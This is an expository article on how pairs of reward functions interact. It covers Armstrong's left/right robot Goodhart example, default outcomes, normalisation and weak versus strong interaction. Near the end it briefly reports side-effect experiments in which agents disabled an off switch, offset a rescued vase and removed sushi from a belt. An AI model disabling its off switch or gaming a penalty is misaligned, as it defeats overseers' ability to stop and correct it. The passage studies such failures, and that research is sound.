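# Positive-sum, zero-sum and negative-sum interactions between reward functions, and the effect of resource limits

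## Reward functions, weighted mixes and where the question comes from

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to outcomes or states. Many systems have to serve more than one. A delivery robot should deliver parcels quickly and handle them gently, and a developer may train a language model to be helpful and harmless. Two reward functions interact positively when progress on one helps the other, and negatively when it harms the other. Between these are cases where an optimiser can pursue either one but has limited time, matter or money to divide between them. The same distinctions apply when several systems, each with its own reward function, share one world.

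The terms positive-sum, zero-sum and negative-sum come from game theory. Their use for reward functions inside a single system draws heavily on a December 2019 forum post by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), and the comments under it.

### Basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the central idea as specifying the agent's goal and leaving it to work out how to behave. A reward function takes a state, an action and the state that follows, and returns one number. A robot vacuum cleaner might earn 1 for each square metre it cleans and 0 for anything else. Below, R1 and R2 are the two reward functions being compared.

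A policy is a complete rule for what an agent does in each situation. "Clean the nearest dirty patch, and go back to the dock when the battery falls below 10%" is a policy, provided it covers every state the cleaner can get into. Ding also allows policies that pick actions at random with fixed probabilities.

The value of a policy is the total reward that it brings in on average from a given starting state. The paper *On Reward-Free RL with Kernel and Neural Function Approximations* (2021) has the formula for games with two players, where the total depends on what both of them do. With one agent it reduces to

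$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t \;\middle|\; s, \pi\right]$$

where π is the policy, s the starting state, r_t the reward at step t and H the number of steps. A policy that earns 1 with probability one half on each of ten turns has a value of 5. (Many treatments also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward later.)

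An optimiser with two reward functions needs a single number to maximise. This is usually a weighted mix, which multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results. The weights may represent how important each reward function is or, if the optimiser does not know which one is right, the probability that each is right. With weights of 0.6 on R1 and 0.4 on R2, an outcome with a reward of 10 under R1 and 4 under R2 scores 7.6.

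The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where neither reward can be raised without lowering the other. Suppose the only three available outcomes give (R1, R2) values of (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1). The first two are on the frontier, but the third isn't, because moving from it to the first raises R1 without lowering R2. An optimiser that maximises a weighted mix with two positive weights always picks an outcome on the frontier, and the weights determine which one.

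Finally, the Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a proxy, or stand-in, for what people want stops improving the real thing or makes it worse. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives test scores for education and step counts for health as everyday examples of proxies. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define the effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimisation, and they sort it into four kinds.

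- In the regressional kind the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for noise.
- In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship fails, as when the wind exceeds what an anemometer can measure.
- In the causal kind the intervention itself breaks the link. A teacher who alters the grades changes the measure and leaves the learning where it was.
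- In the adversarial kind another agent, with aims of its own, exploits the measure. The (possibly legendary) example is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed them.

### Zero-sum, with and without players

In game theory, "zero-sum" has an exact meaning, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put at the centre of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Bacharach's *Zero-sum Games* defines it for two players. Each combination of their strategies gives a payoff u to the first player and v to the second, and the game is zero-sum if u + v = 0 for every combination. Whatever one player wins, the other loses, so their preferences are exactly opposed, and Bacharach concludes that they have nothing to cooperate about.

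The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a game as zero-sum when the players' reward functions satisfy R1(a) = −R2(a) for every joint action a. Common-payoff games are the opposite extreme, where R1 and R2 are equal for every joint action. General-sum games place no restriction on the reward functions, so they can involve both cooperation and competition, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The equation is a condition on two columns of numbers beside a list of outcomes, so it doesn't require two players. A single optimiser that weighs R1 against R2 has such a list, with one row for each policy it could follow, and the classification still applies. The strategic part of the theory does not, because Bacharach's players must each choose without knowing what the other will do, whereas a lone optimiser picks the whole outcome. That leaves the question of trade-offs, namely how much the R2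 score falls, if at all, when the optimiser scores well on R1.

The literal sum is still an unreliable guide, because adding a constant to either column changes it. According to the forum essay *zero sum is a misnomer*, the outcomes of a zero-sum game lie on a line of negative slope even after such rescaling.

### The left/right robot

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) begins with a robot on a row of three squares. Each turn it can move one square left or right, or stay put. One candidate reward function gives 1 point for every turn the robot spends on the left square, and the other gives 1 point for every turn on the right. Neither gives points for the centre. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to the left reward being correct and 49.9% to the right, and it cannot find out more. Its best policy is to go to the left square and stay there forever.

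The robot starts in the centre and, after each move, receives the reward for the square it is on. Armstrong sets no limit on the number of turns, but the comparison is easy to check over 100 turns.

| Policy | Turns on left | Turns on right | Weighted mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left and stay | 100 | 0 | 50.1 |
| Go right and stay | 0 | 100 | 49.9 |
| Left for 50 turns, then cross over once | 50 | 49 | 49.5 |
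| Shuttle back and forth all the time | 25 | 25 | 25.0 |

Shuttling is far off the Pareto frontier, because a single crossing gives both rewards nearly twice as much. The other three policies are on the frontier. Of these, the weighted mix favours an extreme one, and an edge of 0.2 percentage points in the robot's beliefs is enough to leave the right reward with nothing.

Armstrong argues that this policy is optimal according to both rewards, even though it looks like a Goodhart effect in which the slightly likelier reward is a proxy for the correct one. Suppose we ask someone who cares only about turns on the right square whether the robot should simply maximise the more probable reward. They don't yet know the probabilities, but they know that the robot will be uncertain between their reward and one other, and that the two are mutually exclusive, meaning that whenever one is nonzero, the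 other is zero. They also think their reward is equally likely to turn out to be the more probable or the less probable of the two.

In the 100-turn version, two people who each care about only one of the squares should both agree *ex ante*, before the probabilities are known, to a rule of always maximising the more probable reward. That rule gives each of them 100 turns half the time and none the other half, an average of 50. The single crossing gives each 50 or 49 turns, depending on which side the robot visits first, for an average of 49.5, and shuttling gives 25. The loser would object only *ex post*, after learning which reward is more probable. Armstrong adds that two other rules do equally well *ex ante*: always maximising the less probable reward, or choosing one by lot. Before the probabilities are known, all three amount to picking a reward at random and sticking to it.

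Armstrong's argument is sound, but the advantage of the one-sided policy is smaller than his comparison suggests. He compares it with moving back and forth, which wastes half the robot's time. Compared with a single crossing, the one-sided policy gains only half a turn in a hundred, all of it because crossing takes one turn in the centre, where the robot earns no reward. If crossing took no time, the two policies would tie, because when every turn counts equally, a certain 50 turns is worth the same as an even chance of 100.

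Hardly anyone feels that way about things they care about, and Armstrong traces the unease to this. People would not accept a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun in exchange for one that has both. On his account, those who recoil from the robot's policy know something about their own values that the two reward functions leave out. If so, the error is in how the rewards were described, and the optimiser is working correctly.

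### When a one-sided result is harmless

Armstrong turns this diagnosis into four conditions. Where they all hold, he thinks, nobody need be unduly afraid of Goodhart effects.

Armstrong first asks that the system be Bayesian about its rewards, meaning that it maximises the probability-weighted mix of reward functions and not just the most likely one. In the robot example, both approaches lead to the same behaviour, but only because the rewards are mutually exclusive and equally easy to earn. Later in the post, Armstrong adds a square that gives 0.7 per turn under the left reward function and 0.5 under the right. A robot that acts as though the left reward were certain ignores the new square, because the left square gives it 1 per turn. If the robot maximises the mix instead, it goes to the new square and stays, because the expected reward there is about 0.60 per turn (0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499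 × 0.5), against 0.501 on the left square.

The second condition is that the candidates include the ideal reward function and that its probability not be specially penalised. The *ex ante* argument assumed that each reward had an even chance of being the likelier. But designers tend to write proxies that are too simple, and a learning process that favours simple hypotheses will then assign a lower probability to the complicated reward that people really want. Suppose that reward has only a one in ten chance of being the likelier. Maximising the likelier reward now gives it 10 turns in 100 on average, while the single crossing would still give it about 49. If the ideal reward is not among the candidates at all, no weighting of the others can restore it. Armstrong regards this condition as the hardest of the four to meet, and the robot example supports this view, since the case for maximising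 only one reward fails without even odds.

The third is normalisation, which rescales reward functions so that their numbers can be compared or added. Without it, a reward can dominate the mix because its numbers are large. Armstrong notes in the comments that a 1% chance of 100 × R1 would count the same as certainty of R1. He also worries that some candidate rewards will be much easier to satisfy than others, and that a Bayesian optimiser will focus on those that are both easy and not too improbable. For example, increasing a variable labelled "humans have flourishing lives" is much easier than giving people flourishing lives. Armstrong says that normalisation removes this problem entirely, which seems slightly at odds with his admission that every standard method introduces distortions of its own.

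The fourth condition is that if the ideal rewards have diminishing returns, so that each further unit of a good adds less than the one before, the learning process should explicitly account for this. Armstrong shows that even mildly diminishing returns make the robot keep returning to both squares.

All of this assumes that the robot can never learn which reward is correct, as Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment under the post. Shah thinks that in practice a system will need to gather information about the true reward function, and that when it can, it is almost always worse to settle on the most likely reward, or the expected one, and optimise that. If the robot could spend its first turn asking someone which square matters, it would collect 99 turns of the correct reward whatever the answer, compared with an expected 50.1 from going left on a guess. Armstrong agreed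 that things go wrong when a learning process is treated as though no learning were possible. His four conditions therefore apply to the uncertainty that remains after the system has learned what it can, and they don't justify skipping that learning.

### Interaction as a further factor

Armstrong treats the interaction between the rewards separately from the four conditions. It matters most when one of the conditions fails, because it affects how much reward an error then loses. With only the original three squares, the frontier is very nearly a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100), and a tiny shift in belief across the 50% mark moves the robot from one end to the other. The extra square gives 0.7 to the left reward and 0.5 to the right, and its mirror image gives 0.5 and 0.7. If both are added, 100 turns on the first yield (70, 50), ignoring travel, which is well outside the old line.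 The robot now leaves these shared squares for the left one only if its confidence in the left reward exceeds 62.5%. A small error around 50% still moves it from one shared square to the other, but the losing side then loses only 0.2 per turn instead of 1. Armstrong calls such a frontier rounded, and he expects a naive Bayesian mix to do tolerably well on one even if some of the four conditions do not hold. Where the rewards damage each other, he expects everything to get worse.

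Flo and Armstrong disagreed about which of these cases is typical. Flo, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, found the list of factors convincing but feared that interactions between rewards would tend to be negative-sum because resources are limited. Armstrong replied that situations with limited resources can be positive-sum, and that most of the economy is an example. He thought the real problem was antagonistic preferences, where a win for one is a loss for the other. His example was a wish for as many flourishing lives as possible set against negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering is what counts. In later comments, Armstrong withdrew his first wording about negative sums and tried out an informal distinction between weak and strong interaction. Flo's worry and his reply are partly compatible, since two rewards whose goals don't conflict can still require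 the same last unit of a resource.

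## Choosing the default outcome, the scale and the test

Whether limited resources make two rewards interact negatively depends on the outcome against which losses are measured. In the comments under his post, Armstrong pointed out that positive, zero and negative sums are all relative to a default outcome. He later withdrew a comment calling defaults tricky and often subjective, but that remark holds up well.

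The gain of an outcome x under reward function R_i is the value of x minus the value of the default outcome d:

$$g_i(x) = R_i(x) - R_i(d)$$

Suppose x scores 6 under both R1 and R2. If the default is (0, 0), the gains are +6 and +6, which sum to 12, so x is positive-sum. If the default is (7, 7), the gains are −1 and −1, which sum to −2, so x is negative-sum. A comment under *zero sum is a misnomer* gives the example of two people who arm-wrestle for a candy bar. Their match is zero-sum if they would otherwise have split the bar, positive-sum if neither would have had any, and negative-sum if each would have had a bar anyway.

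An optimiser that maximises a weighted mix chooses the same policy whatever the default is, because moving the default shifts every outcome's score by the same amount and changes only how the outcomes are described. Other decision rules do depend on the default. Suppose the only possible outcomes are (8, 3) and (5, 5), and a rule picks the one with the larger product of gains. With a default of (0, 0), the products are 24 and 25, so the rule picks (5, 5). With a default of (4, 0), they are 12 and 5, so it picks (8, 3).

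### What to count gains from

For example, a robot might have to tidy a workshop and look after a leaking water tank. R1 gives a point for each shelf it tidies, and R2 gives a point for each litre in the tank at the end of the day. The tank holds 10 litres in the morning and would hold 4 by evening if nobody did anything. Keeping it full would take the robot all day. If the robot ignored the tank, it could tidy 8 shelves. It divides its time and ends the day with 6 shelves tidied and 7 litres in the tank.

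| Default | Value of the default (R1, R2) | Gains of (6, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | (0, 10) | (+6, −3) |
| Inaction all day | (0, 4) | (+6, +3) |
| A coin toss that gives the whole day to one reward | (4, 7) | (+2, 0) |

So the robot has harmed R2, helped it or left it alone, depending on the row.

Anyone can observe the starting state, but if it is the default, the robot gets blamed for water that would have leaked away anyway. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed how this can affect a learning agent in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. To discourage side effects, meaning unnecessary disruption in the course of a task, they subtracted a penalty from the task reward. The penalty grows with the difference between the current state and a baseline state, which serves as the default.

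One of their measures of that difference, attainable utility, is close to a count of gains and losses across many rewards. It takes a set of other reward functions, compares the most an agent could earn under each from the current state and from the baseline, and averages the differences. Another measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states.

In one of their small grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as fast without touching the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, agents under either of these penalties took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change from that state. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

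Using inaction as the default avoids this mistake. Krakovna and colleagues define inaction as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the beginning, and with that baseline their agents left the sushi alone. In another grid world, however, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would break if the agent did nothing, so an intact vase departs from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its 50 points and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. The penalty seems more at fault than the default. If R2 counts intact vases, saving the vase is a gain of 1 over inaction, and letting it break afterwards would lose that gain.

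Krakovna and colleagues also tried a baseline that restarts at every step, comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With an allowance for delayed effects, this prevented both failures. But almost any action looks acceptable when the default is very bad. They give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any given moment means a crash, so an agent that spills coffee in the car receives no penalty for it.

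Armstrong's own default is an outcome in which nobody tries to increase or decrease either reward. In the workshop, this is the same as inaction, but the two would differ if the robot had a third job, such as watering plants from the same tank. If watering takes a litre a day, the tank ends the day at 3 litres with no effort on R1 or R2, and at 4 litres under complete inaction. Armstrong's default suits a comparison between two rewards because it leaves the rest of the system's behaviour in place. It is harder to apply when resources are already in use for one of the rewards, since withdrawing them is also a change.

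Bargaining theory has a different candidate, the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if there is no deal. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assigned the number zero to no cooperation between two people who could both gain by cooperating. In his example, Bill and Jack can swap goods but have no money. Bill's five goods are worth 12 to him in total, and Jack's four are worth 6 to Jack. Nash measures each man's gain from these starting values. In the solution, they swap everything except Bill's box and Jack's hat, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, describes the same reference point as the utility of the status quo.

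Nash's 1950 paper has no opening phase in which the players threaten what they will do if talks fail, although *zero sum is a misnomer* says Nash's paper includes one. Nash assumes that neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent, so neither can worsen the other's default outcome. Where threats are possible, the players also compete over the default, which makes it a poor baseline.

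"No deal" is a real possibility for Bill and Jack because they can refuse to trade, but reward functions inside one optimiser can't refuse anything, so someone has to stipulate what disagreement would mean. The idea of a "no deal" outcome is still usable. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, 2023) treats a person who is unsure which moral theory is right as though different parts of that person, each committed to one theory, were bargaining. For two rewards, a natural stipulation is the "random dictator" that Armstrong describes in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019). A lottery picks one reward function according to the probabilities, and the system then follows the best policy for that one. The coin toss in the table is an example with even odds.

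The choice of default changes the result for the left/right robot. Over 100 turns, no effort means staying in the centre and scoring (0, 0). Compared with that, going left and staying there has gains of (+100, 0), so the right reward loses nothing. The random dictator scores (50.1, 49.9) on average, and compared with that default the gains are (+49.9, −49.9), a pure transfer from the right reward to the left reward.

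Both counts are valid. Inaction, or no effort, is the better default for finding out whether pursuing R1 damages R2, while the random dictator is better for finding out whether R1 has received more than its share.

### Putting both rewards on one scale

Adding a constant to a reward function does not change the gains, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Multiplying the function by a constant does rescale them. Suppose an outcome has gains of (+3, −1), which sum to +2. Multiplying R2 by 100 changes the gains to (+3, −100) and the sum to −97, yet R2 still ranks all outcomes, and all lotteries over outcomes, in the same order. In Nash's theory, a person's preferences determine a utility function u only up to au + b, with a greater than zero. Setting the no-deal outcome to zero fixes b but leaves a undetermined.

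Nash's solution is the same at any scale because it maximises the product of the two gains. If we multiply all of Jack's numbers by 100, every product grows a hundredfold, so the same bargain still has the largest product. A rule that maximised the sum would now leave Bill with nothing, because each of his possessions would add more to the total in Jack's hands than in his own. This includes the ball, which was originally worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack.

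A weighted mix is a sum, so it has the same weakness. A commenter on Armstrong's post showed that changing a reward's scale is equivalent to changing its probability. If the values of the right reward double, the left/right robot behaves as though that reward's probability had risen from 49.9% to about 66.6%. An arbitrary choice of units can therefore matter more than the evidence about which reward is correct.

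The simplest remedy is range normalisation, also known as min-max or zero-one normalisation. It sets the worst attainable value of each reward to 0 and the best to 1:

$$\hat{R}_i(x) = \frac{R_i(x) - \min R_i}{\max R_i - \min R_i}$$

An example in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, another post by Armstrong, shows why some step of this kind is necessary. Someone gives 99% credence to average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average well-being, and 1% to total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. They can create one person with a utility of 2 or a thousand people with a utility of 1 each. Without rescaling, the expected values are 2 and 10.99, so the choice follows total utilitarianism despite its 1% credence. If we rescale both theories to run from 0 to 1 over these two options, the values become 0.99 and 0.01, and creating one person is the better choice.

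*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) interprets the method using a player who wants to maximise the reward and an enemy who wants to minimise it. The range is the amount of utility the player would give up to take control of the decisions from the enemy.

Range normalisation can exaggerate small differences in a reward. Suppose R2 varies only between 6.9 and 7.0 whatever the system does, while R1 varies between 0 and 10. After normalisation, a drop of 0.1 in R2 counts as much as a drop of 10 in R1. A single possible catastrophe can also widen a reward's range so much that its everyday differences count for almost nothing after normalisation, even if no sensible policy would lead to the catastrophe.

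A commenter under *Intertheoretic utility comparison* objected to this influence of remote possibilities and suggested making a dollar worth the same under every theory, but then found a flaw in the proposal. If a theory has diminishing returns to money, each dollar matters more when the theory receives fewer of them. Equalising the value of a dollar then lowers the theory's weight, so it receives still less, and in the limit it gets nothing. Armstrong had doubts about range normalisation too, since a method that depends on the worst case seems open to extortion, but he found it had the best formal properties of the methods he compared. For instance, it gives the same result if someone lists the same policy twice.

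The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli both objected that equalising the best and worst values was arbitrary, because one could just as well equalise, say, the distance from the average to the best. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that the principle of equal say, under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions, gives a reason to choose. They tentatively favour equalising the variance instead, a measure of how widely the values spread around their average. Armstrong worries that the result of equalising variance can change when someone distinguishes between situations by details that are irrelevant to every theory, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal.

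They also distinguish narrow normalisation, which rescales within each decision, from broad normalisation, which uses one scale for all the decisions that might come up. Narrow normalisation is easier to carry out, but it can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate choices. It also prevents any decision from mattering more under one theory than under another, even though whether to tell a lie may be a minor question for a utilitarian and a serious one for a follower of Kant.

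The random dictator can set the scale as well as the default. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong divides each reward by the gap between what its best policy earns and what the random dictator earns. He notes that this counts probability twice. For example, if two mutually exclusive rewards, each worth at most 1, have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the random dictator earns 0.9 under the more likely reward and 0.1 under the other, so the gaps are 0.1 and 0.9. Dividing by the gaps and then weighting by the probabilities turns odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1.

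Since every method has a cost, it helps to know which judgments don't need a common scale at all.

| Judgment | After multiplying one reward by a positive number | After moving the default |
|---|---|---|
| Order of outcomes under each reward | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Sign of each gain | Unchanged | Can change |
| Sign of the sum of gains | Can change, if the gains have opposite signs | Can change |
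| Which of two outcomes has the larger sum | Can change | Unchanged |
| Which of two outcomes has the larger product of (positive) gains | Unchanged | Can change |

If both gains are positive or both are negative, the sign of their sum doesn't depend on the scale used for each. It can depend on the scale when one is positive and the other negative, which is also when people most want to rely on the sum. Money provides a common scale. In an example from *Positive sum doesn’t mean “win-win”* (2026), one person gains $5 and another loses $2, which is positive-sum in dollars. The post limits the term to resources because, when one person's utility rises and another's falls, rescaling one of them can give the sum either sign.

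### Armstrong's two grids

Armstrong's post extends the left/right robot example in two ways that show how the tests differ. One grid has the two shared squares described earlier, called compromise squares here. The other replaces them with hostile squares, which are worth 1.5 under one reward and −0.1 under the other. The robot still gives the left reward a probability of 50.1%, and the default is the centre square, worth (0, 0). The table shows the square the robot chooses in each grid and its values per turn.

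| Grid | Left reward | Right reward | Weighted mix | Sum of gains | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0.501 | 1.0 | 0 |
| With compromise squares | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| With hostile squares | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.702 | 1.4 | −0.1 |

Armstrong presented the hostile grid as the bad case and at first described it as negative-sum. A commenter replied that the sum couldn't be what mattered, because it is larger in the hostile grid than in the compromise grid. Armstrong answered that sums depend on the default. The commenter pointed out that changing the default adds the same amount to both sums, so the hostile grid's is still larger by 0.2.

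To the commenter, the problem seemed to be that the best states for one reward are bad for the other. "Negative min", meaning that the smallest gain is below zero, would describe this more accurately. It is a weaker condition than a negative sum, which requires at least one negative gain, because a negative gain can occur alongside a larger positive one, as it does here. Armstrong conceded that his negative-sum formulation was wrong and corrected the post, which now refers to gains and losses from trade and to negative interactions. The discussion then turned to the shape of the Pareto frontier.

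The commenter was right about the wording, but the comparison of sums assumes that both grids use the same scale and have the same default. Each reward ranges from 0 to 1 in the compromise grid and from −0.1 to 1.5 in the hostile grid. Narrow normalisation would divide the gains in each grid by that grid's range, giving the hostile square gains of about (+0.94, −0.06) and a sum of 0.875, well below the compromise square's 1.2. Broad normalisation would divide the gains in both grids by the same number, so the hostile grid would stay ahead. The grids have the same default if we use the centre square, but not if we use the random dictator.

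### What the sum and the smallest gain each miss

The sum captures an advantage of the hostile policy that the smallest gain does not. If each reward is equally likely to be the favoured one, the *ex ante* expected value for each is half the sum, which is 0.7 per turn in the hostile grid and 0.6 in the compromise grid. This is why Armstrong could say that even a person who cares only about the right square would accept the hostile policy before learning the probabilities.

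A positive sum also means that the winners may be able to compensate the losers. Economists call a change a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain enough that they could make the losers whole, and a Pareto improvement if at least one person gains and nobody loses. *Positive sum doesn’t mean “win-win”* lists the conditions for turning the first into the second. The winnings must be transferable and divisible, everyone must know the size of the gains and losses, and the winners must be able to commit to paying.

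A robot can divide its turns between squares, though it can't transfer points from one reward function to another. In the hostile grid, spending 50 turns on each hostile square gives both rewards 70 points, ignoring travel. The same division between the friendly grid's two compromise squares gives each only 60, so the hostile grid allows a better even split. The robot doesn't choose that split because it scores 70 on the weighted mix, while 100 turns on the hostile square that favours the left reward score 70.16. This choice leaves the right reward with −10 points instead of +70.

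The sum doesn't show that drop, since it is 140 in both cases. The smallest gain does, and its sign doesn't depend on the scale of either reward. Roth's work on Nash's solution gives some support for treating the default as a floor. Nash assumed that bargainers would not settle for an outcome if another were better for both. Roth proved that replacing this assumption with strict individual rationality, the condition that each bargainer ends up better off than at the status quo, gives the same solution.

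A floor is a crude test on its own, though. Gains of (+1000, −0.001) fail it, while gains of (+0.1, +0.1) pass even if (+5, +5) was available. The sign of the smallest gain also doesn't show how serious a loss is, and comparing the sizes of losses under different rewards again requires a common scale.

A test that counts only losses can also miss changes that people would want to know about. Krakovna and colleagues gave an agent the option to disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With inaction as the baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only decreases in reachability or attainable utility, but not when the penalty also counted increases. Presumably, staying on gave the agent more options than inaction would have, and a penalty on decreases ignores extra options.

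For the left/right robot, the original grid is the most awkward case. The right reward gets nothing, but its gain measured from the centre square is 0, so the smallest gain isn't negative and the policy passes the test. Measuring gains from the random dictator instead changes this, but that default has to be worked out separately for each grid, because the robot would go to the best square for whichever reward won the lottery.

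| Grid | Random dictator's value per turn (left, right) | Gains of the robot's choice | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.501, 0.499) | (+0.499, −0.499) | 0 |
| With compromise squares | (0.501, 0.499) | (+0.199, +0.001) | 0.2 |
| With hostile squares | (0.702, 0.698) | (+0.798, −0.798) | 0 |

Measured from this default, the compromise grid is the only one with a positive sum and the only one where neither reward loses, so both tests favour it, although the right reward gains only 0.001. The hostile grid is zero-sum, so Armstrong's original wording is still wrong. But the right reward now loses 0.798 per turn there, compared with 0.1 when measured from the centre square, because the loss includes what it would have earned by winning the lottery.

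## Telling weak interaction from strong interaction

Armstrong replaced his negative-sum wording with informal definitions based on what happens to R2 as an optimiser uses a fixed budget to raise R1.

- Two rewards are zero-sum if the optimiser can raise either one roughly independently of the other.
- They are weakly positive-sum if raising R1 makes R2 easier to raise, and weakly negative-sum if it makes R2 harder to raise.
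- They are strongly positive-sum if raising R1 raises R2 as well, and strongly negative-sum if it lowers R2.

Suppose a farmer's R1 counts crates of apples. If R2 counts jars of honey, the interaction is weakly positive, because apple blossom lets each hive produce more honey but yields none without hives. If R2 counts nesting birds, the interaction is strongly positive, because birds will move into the trees without any help. If R2 counts wheat and the trees shade the field, the interaction is weakly negative, because each hour of sowing yields less. If R2 counts trout and fertiliser from the orchard washes into their stream, the interaction is strongly negative, because the fish die whether or not anyone spends money on them.

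Potatoes in a distant field would be zero-sum with apples in Armstrong's sense, but "no interaction" is a clearer name for this case because a game theorist wouldn't call it zero-sum. Each hour of work adds to one crop without reducing the other, so the total gain over doing nothing is more than zero. The total stays constant only when the farmer moves an hour from one crop to the other and an hour is worth the same in both.

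Armstrong separated weak from strong because he expected diminishing returns to soften weak negative interactions but not to solve strong ones.

### The definitions as formulas

Armstrong gave no formulas, so what follows is a rendering of his definitions. Let x1 and x2 be the parts of the budget that the optimiser spends on R1 and R2, and let V1 and V2 be the resulting values. The default is to spend nothing on either. The value under R2 then splits into two terms:

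$$V_2(x_1, x_2) = V_2(x_1, 0) + \big[V_2(x_1, x_2) - V_2(x_1, 0)\big]$$

The first term is the value of R2 when nothing is spent on it, and the bracket is what spending x2 adds. The interaction is strong if the first term changes with x1. It is weak if x1 changes only the bracket, meaning how much a unit of x2 adds to R2. If x1 changes neither, there is no interaction.

Real cases can combine weak and strong effects. Fertiliser might kill the trout already in the stream and also leave fewer survivors from each batch the farmer adds. The effect can also run in only one direction, although Armstrong writes as if it were mutual. Birds that nest in apple trees, for example, may do nothing for the apples. The test therefore has to be done once for each reward.

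### The weak case with a budget of 10

Suppose the optimiser has a budget of 10 and the values are

$$V_1 = x_1(1 + c\,x_2), \qquad V_2 = x_2(1 + c\,x_1)$$

The interaction is weak because V2 is 0 whenever x2 is 0, whatever x1 is. The number c sets the sign and size of the interaction. An even split gives each reward 5 when c = 0, 6.25 when c = 0.05 and 3.75 when c = −0.05. Putting all of the resource into one reward gives that reward 10 and the other 0, whatever c is.

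On a graph with V1 along the bottom and V2 up the side, all three frontiers therefore run from (10, 0) to (0, 10). They differ between those points because V1 + V2 = 10 + 2c·x1·x2. When c = 0, the total is always 10 and the frontier is a straight line. When c = 0.05, the total rises to 12.5 in the middle, so the frontier bows away from the origin. When c = −0.05, the total falls to 7.5 in the middle, so the frontier bows toward the origin.

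The shape determines what a weighted mix picks. If p is the probability of R1, the mix is

$$pV_1 + (1-p)V_2 = p\,x_1 + (1-p)\,x_2 + c\,x_1x_2$$

With c = 0, a unit spent on R1 adds p and a unit spent on R2 adds 1 − p, so the whole budget goes to the more likely reward, as with the left/right robot. With c = 0.05, the last term adds value when the budget is split. Replacing x2 with 10 − x1 and setting the derivative to zero gives x1 = 5 + 10(2p − 1). This lies between 0 and 10 when p is between 25% and 75%, so the budget is split in that range. With c = −0.05, the last term subtracts value whenever the budget is split, so the whole budget again goes to one reward.

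| Probability of R1 | (V1, V2) at c = 0 | (V1, V2) at c = 0.05 | (V1, V2) at c = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | (0, 10) | (6.23, 6.27) | (0, 10) |
| 50.1% | (10, 0) | (6.27, 6.23) | (10, 0) |
| 60% | (10, 0) | (8.05, 4.05) | (10, 0) |
| 75% | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |

Near even odds, a change of 0.2 percentage points in belief makes R2 lose all 10 of its points on the straight and inward-bowed frontiers, but only 0.04 points on the outward-bowed one. A commenter under Armstrong's post expected real frontiers to have both inward-bowed and outward-bowed stretches. On this view, the mix jumps across the inward-bowed stretches when beliefs shift, but the outward-bowed stretches usually keep it from going entirely to one reward.

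### Why randomising flattens an inward bow

At c = −0.05, an optimiser that must choose a single division of the budget and treat both rewards equally can give each at most 3.75. If it tosses a fair coin to decide which reward gets the whole budget, each has an even chance of 10, for an expected value of 5. Biased coins produce the other points on the straight line between (10, 0) and (0, 10), and an inward-bowed frontier lies below that line. The frontier of expected values is therefore the same as if there were no interaction. Tossing a coin doesn't help at c = 0.05, because the expected value of 5 is less than the 6.25 each reward gets from an even split.

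Without the coin, no choice of weights makes (3.75, 3.75) the best division for the mix, because the mix scores 3.75 there whatever p is and always scores at least 5 at the better of the two extremes. Yet (3.75, 3.75) is on the frontier for an optimiser that can't randomise, since no other division gives both rewards more. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives the general result for reinforcement learning with several objectives. Maximising weighted sums for all possible weights finds every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random, but can miss some if they must be deterministic.

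Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, describe the shape in more detail for problems in which an agent acts indefinitely and is evaluated on its average cost per step. They assume finitely many states and actions, and that under any fixed policy the system settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. The achievable combinations of average costs then form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Each corner comes from a deterministic policy. The frontier consists of some of the polytope's faces, so it never bows inward.

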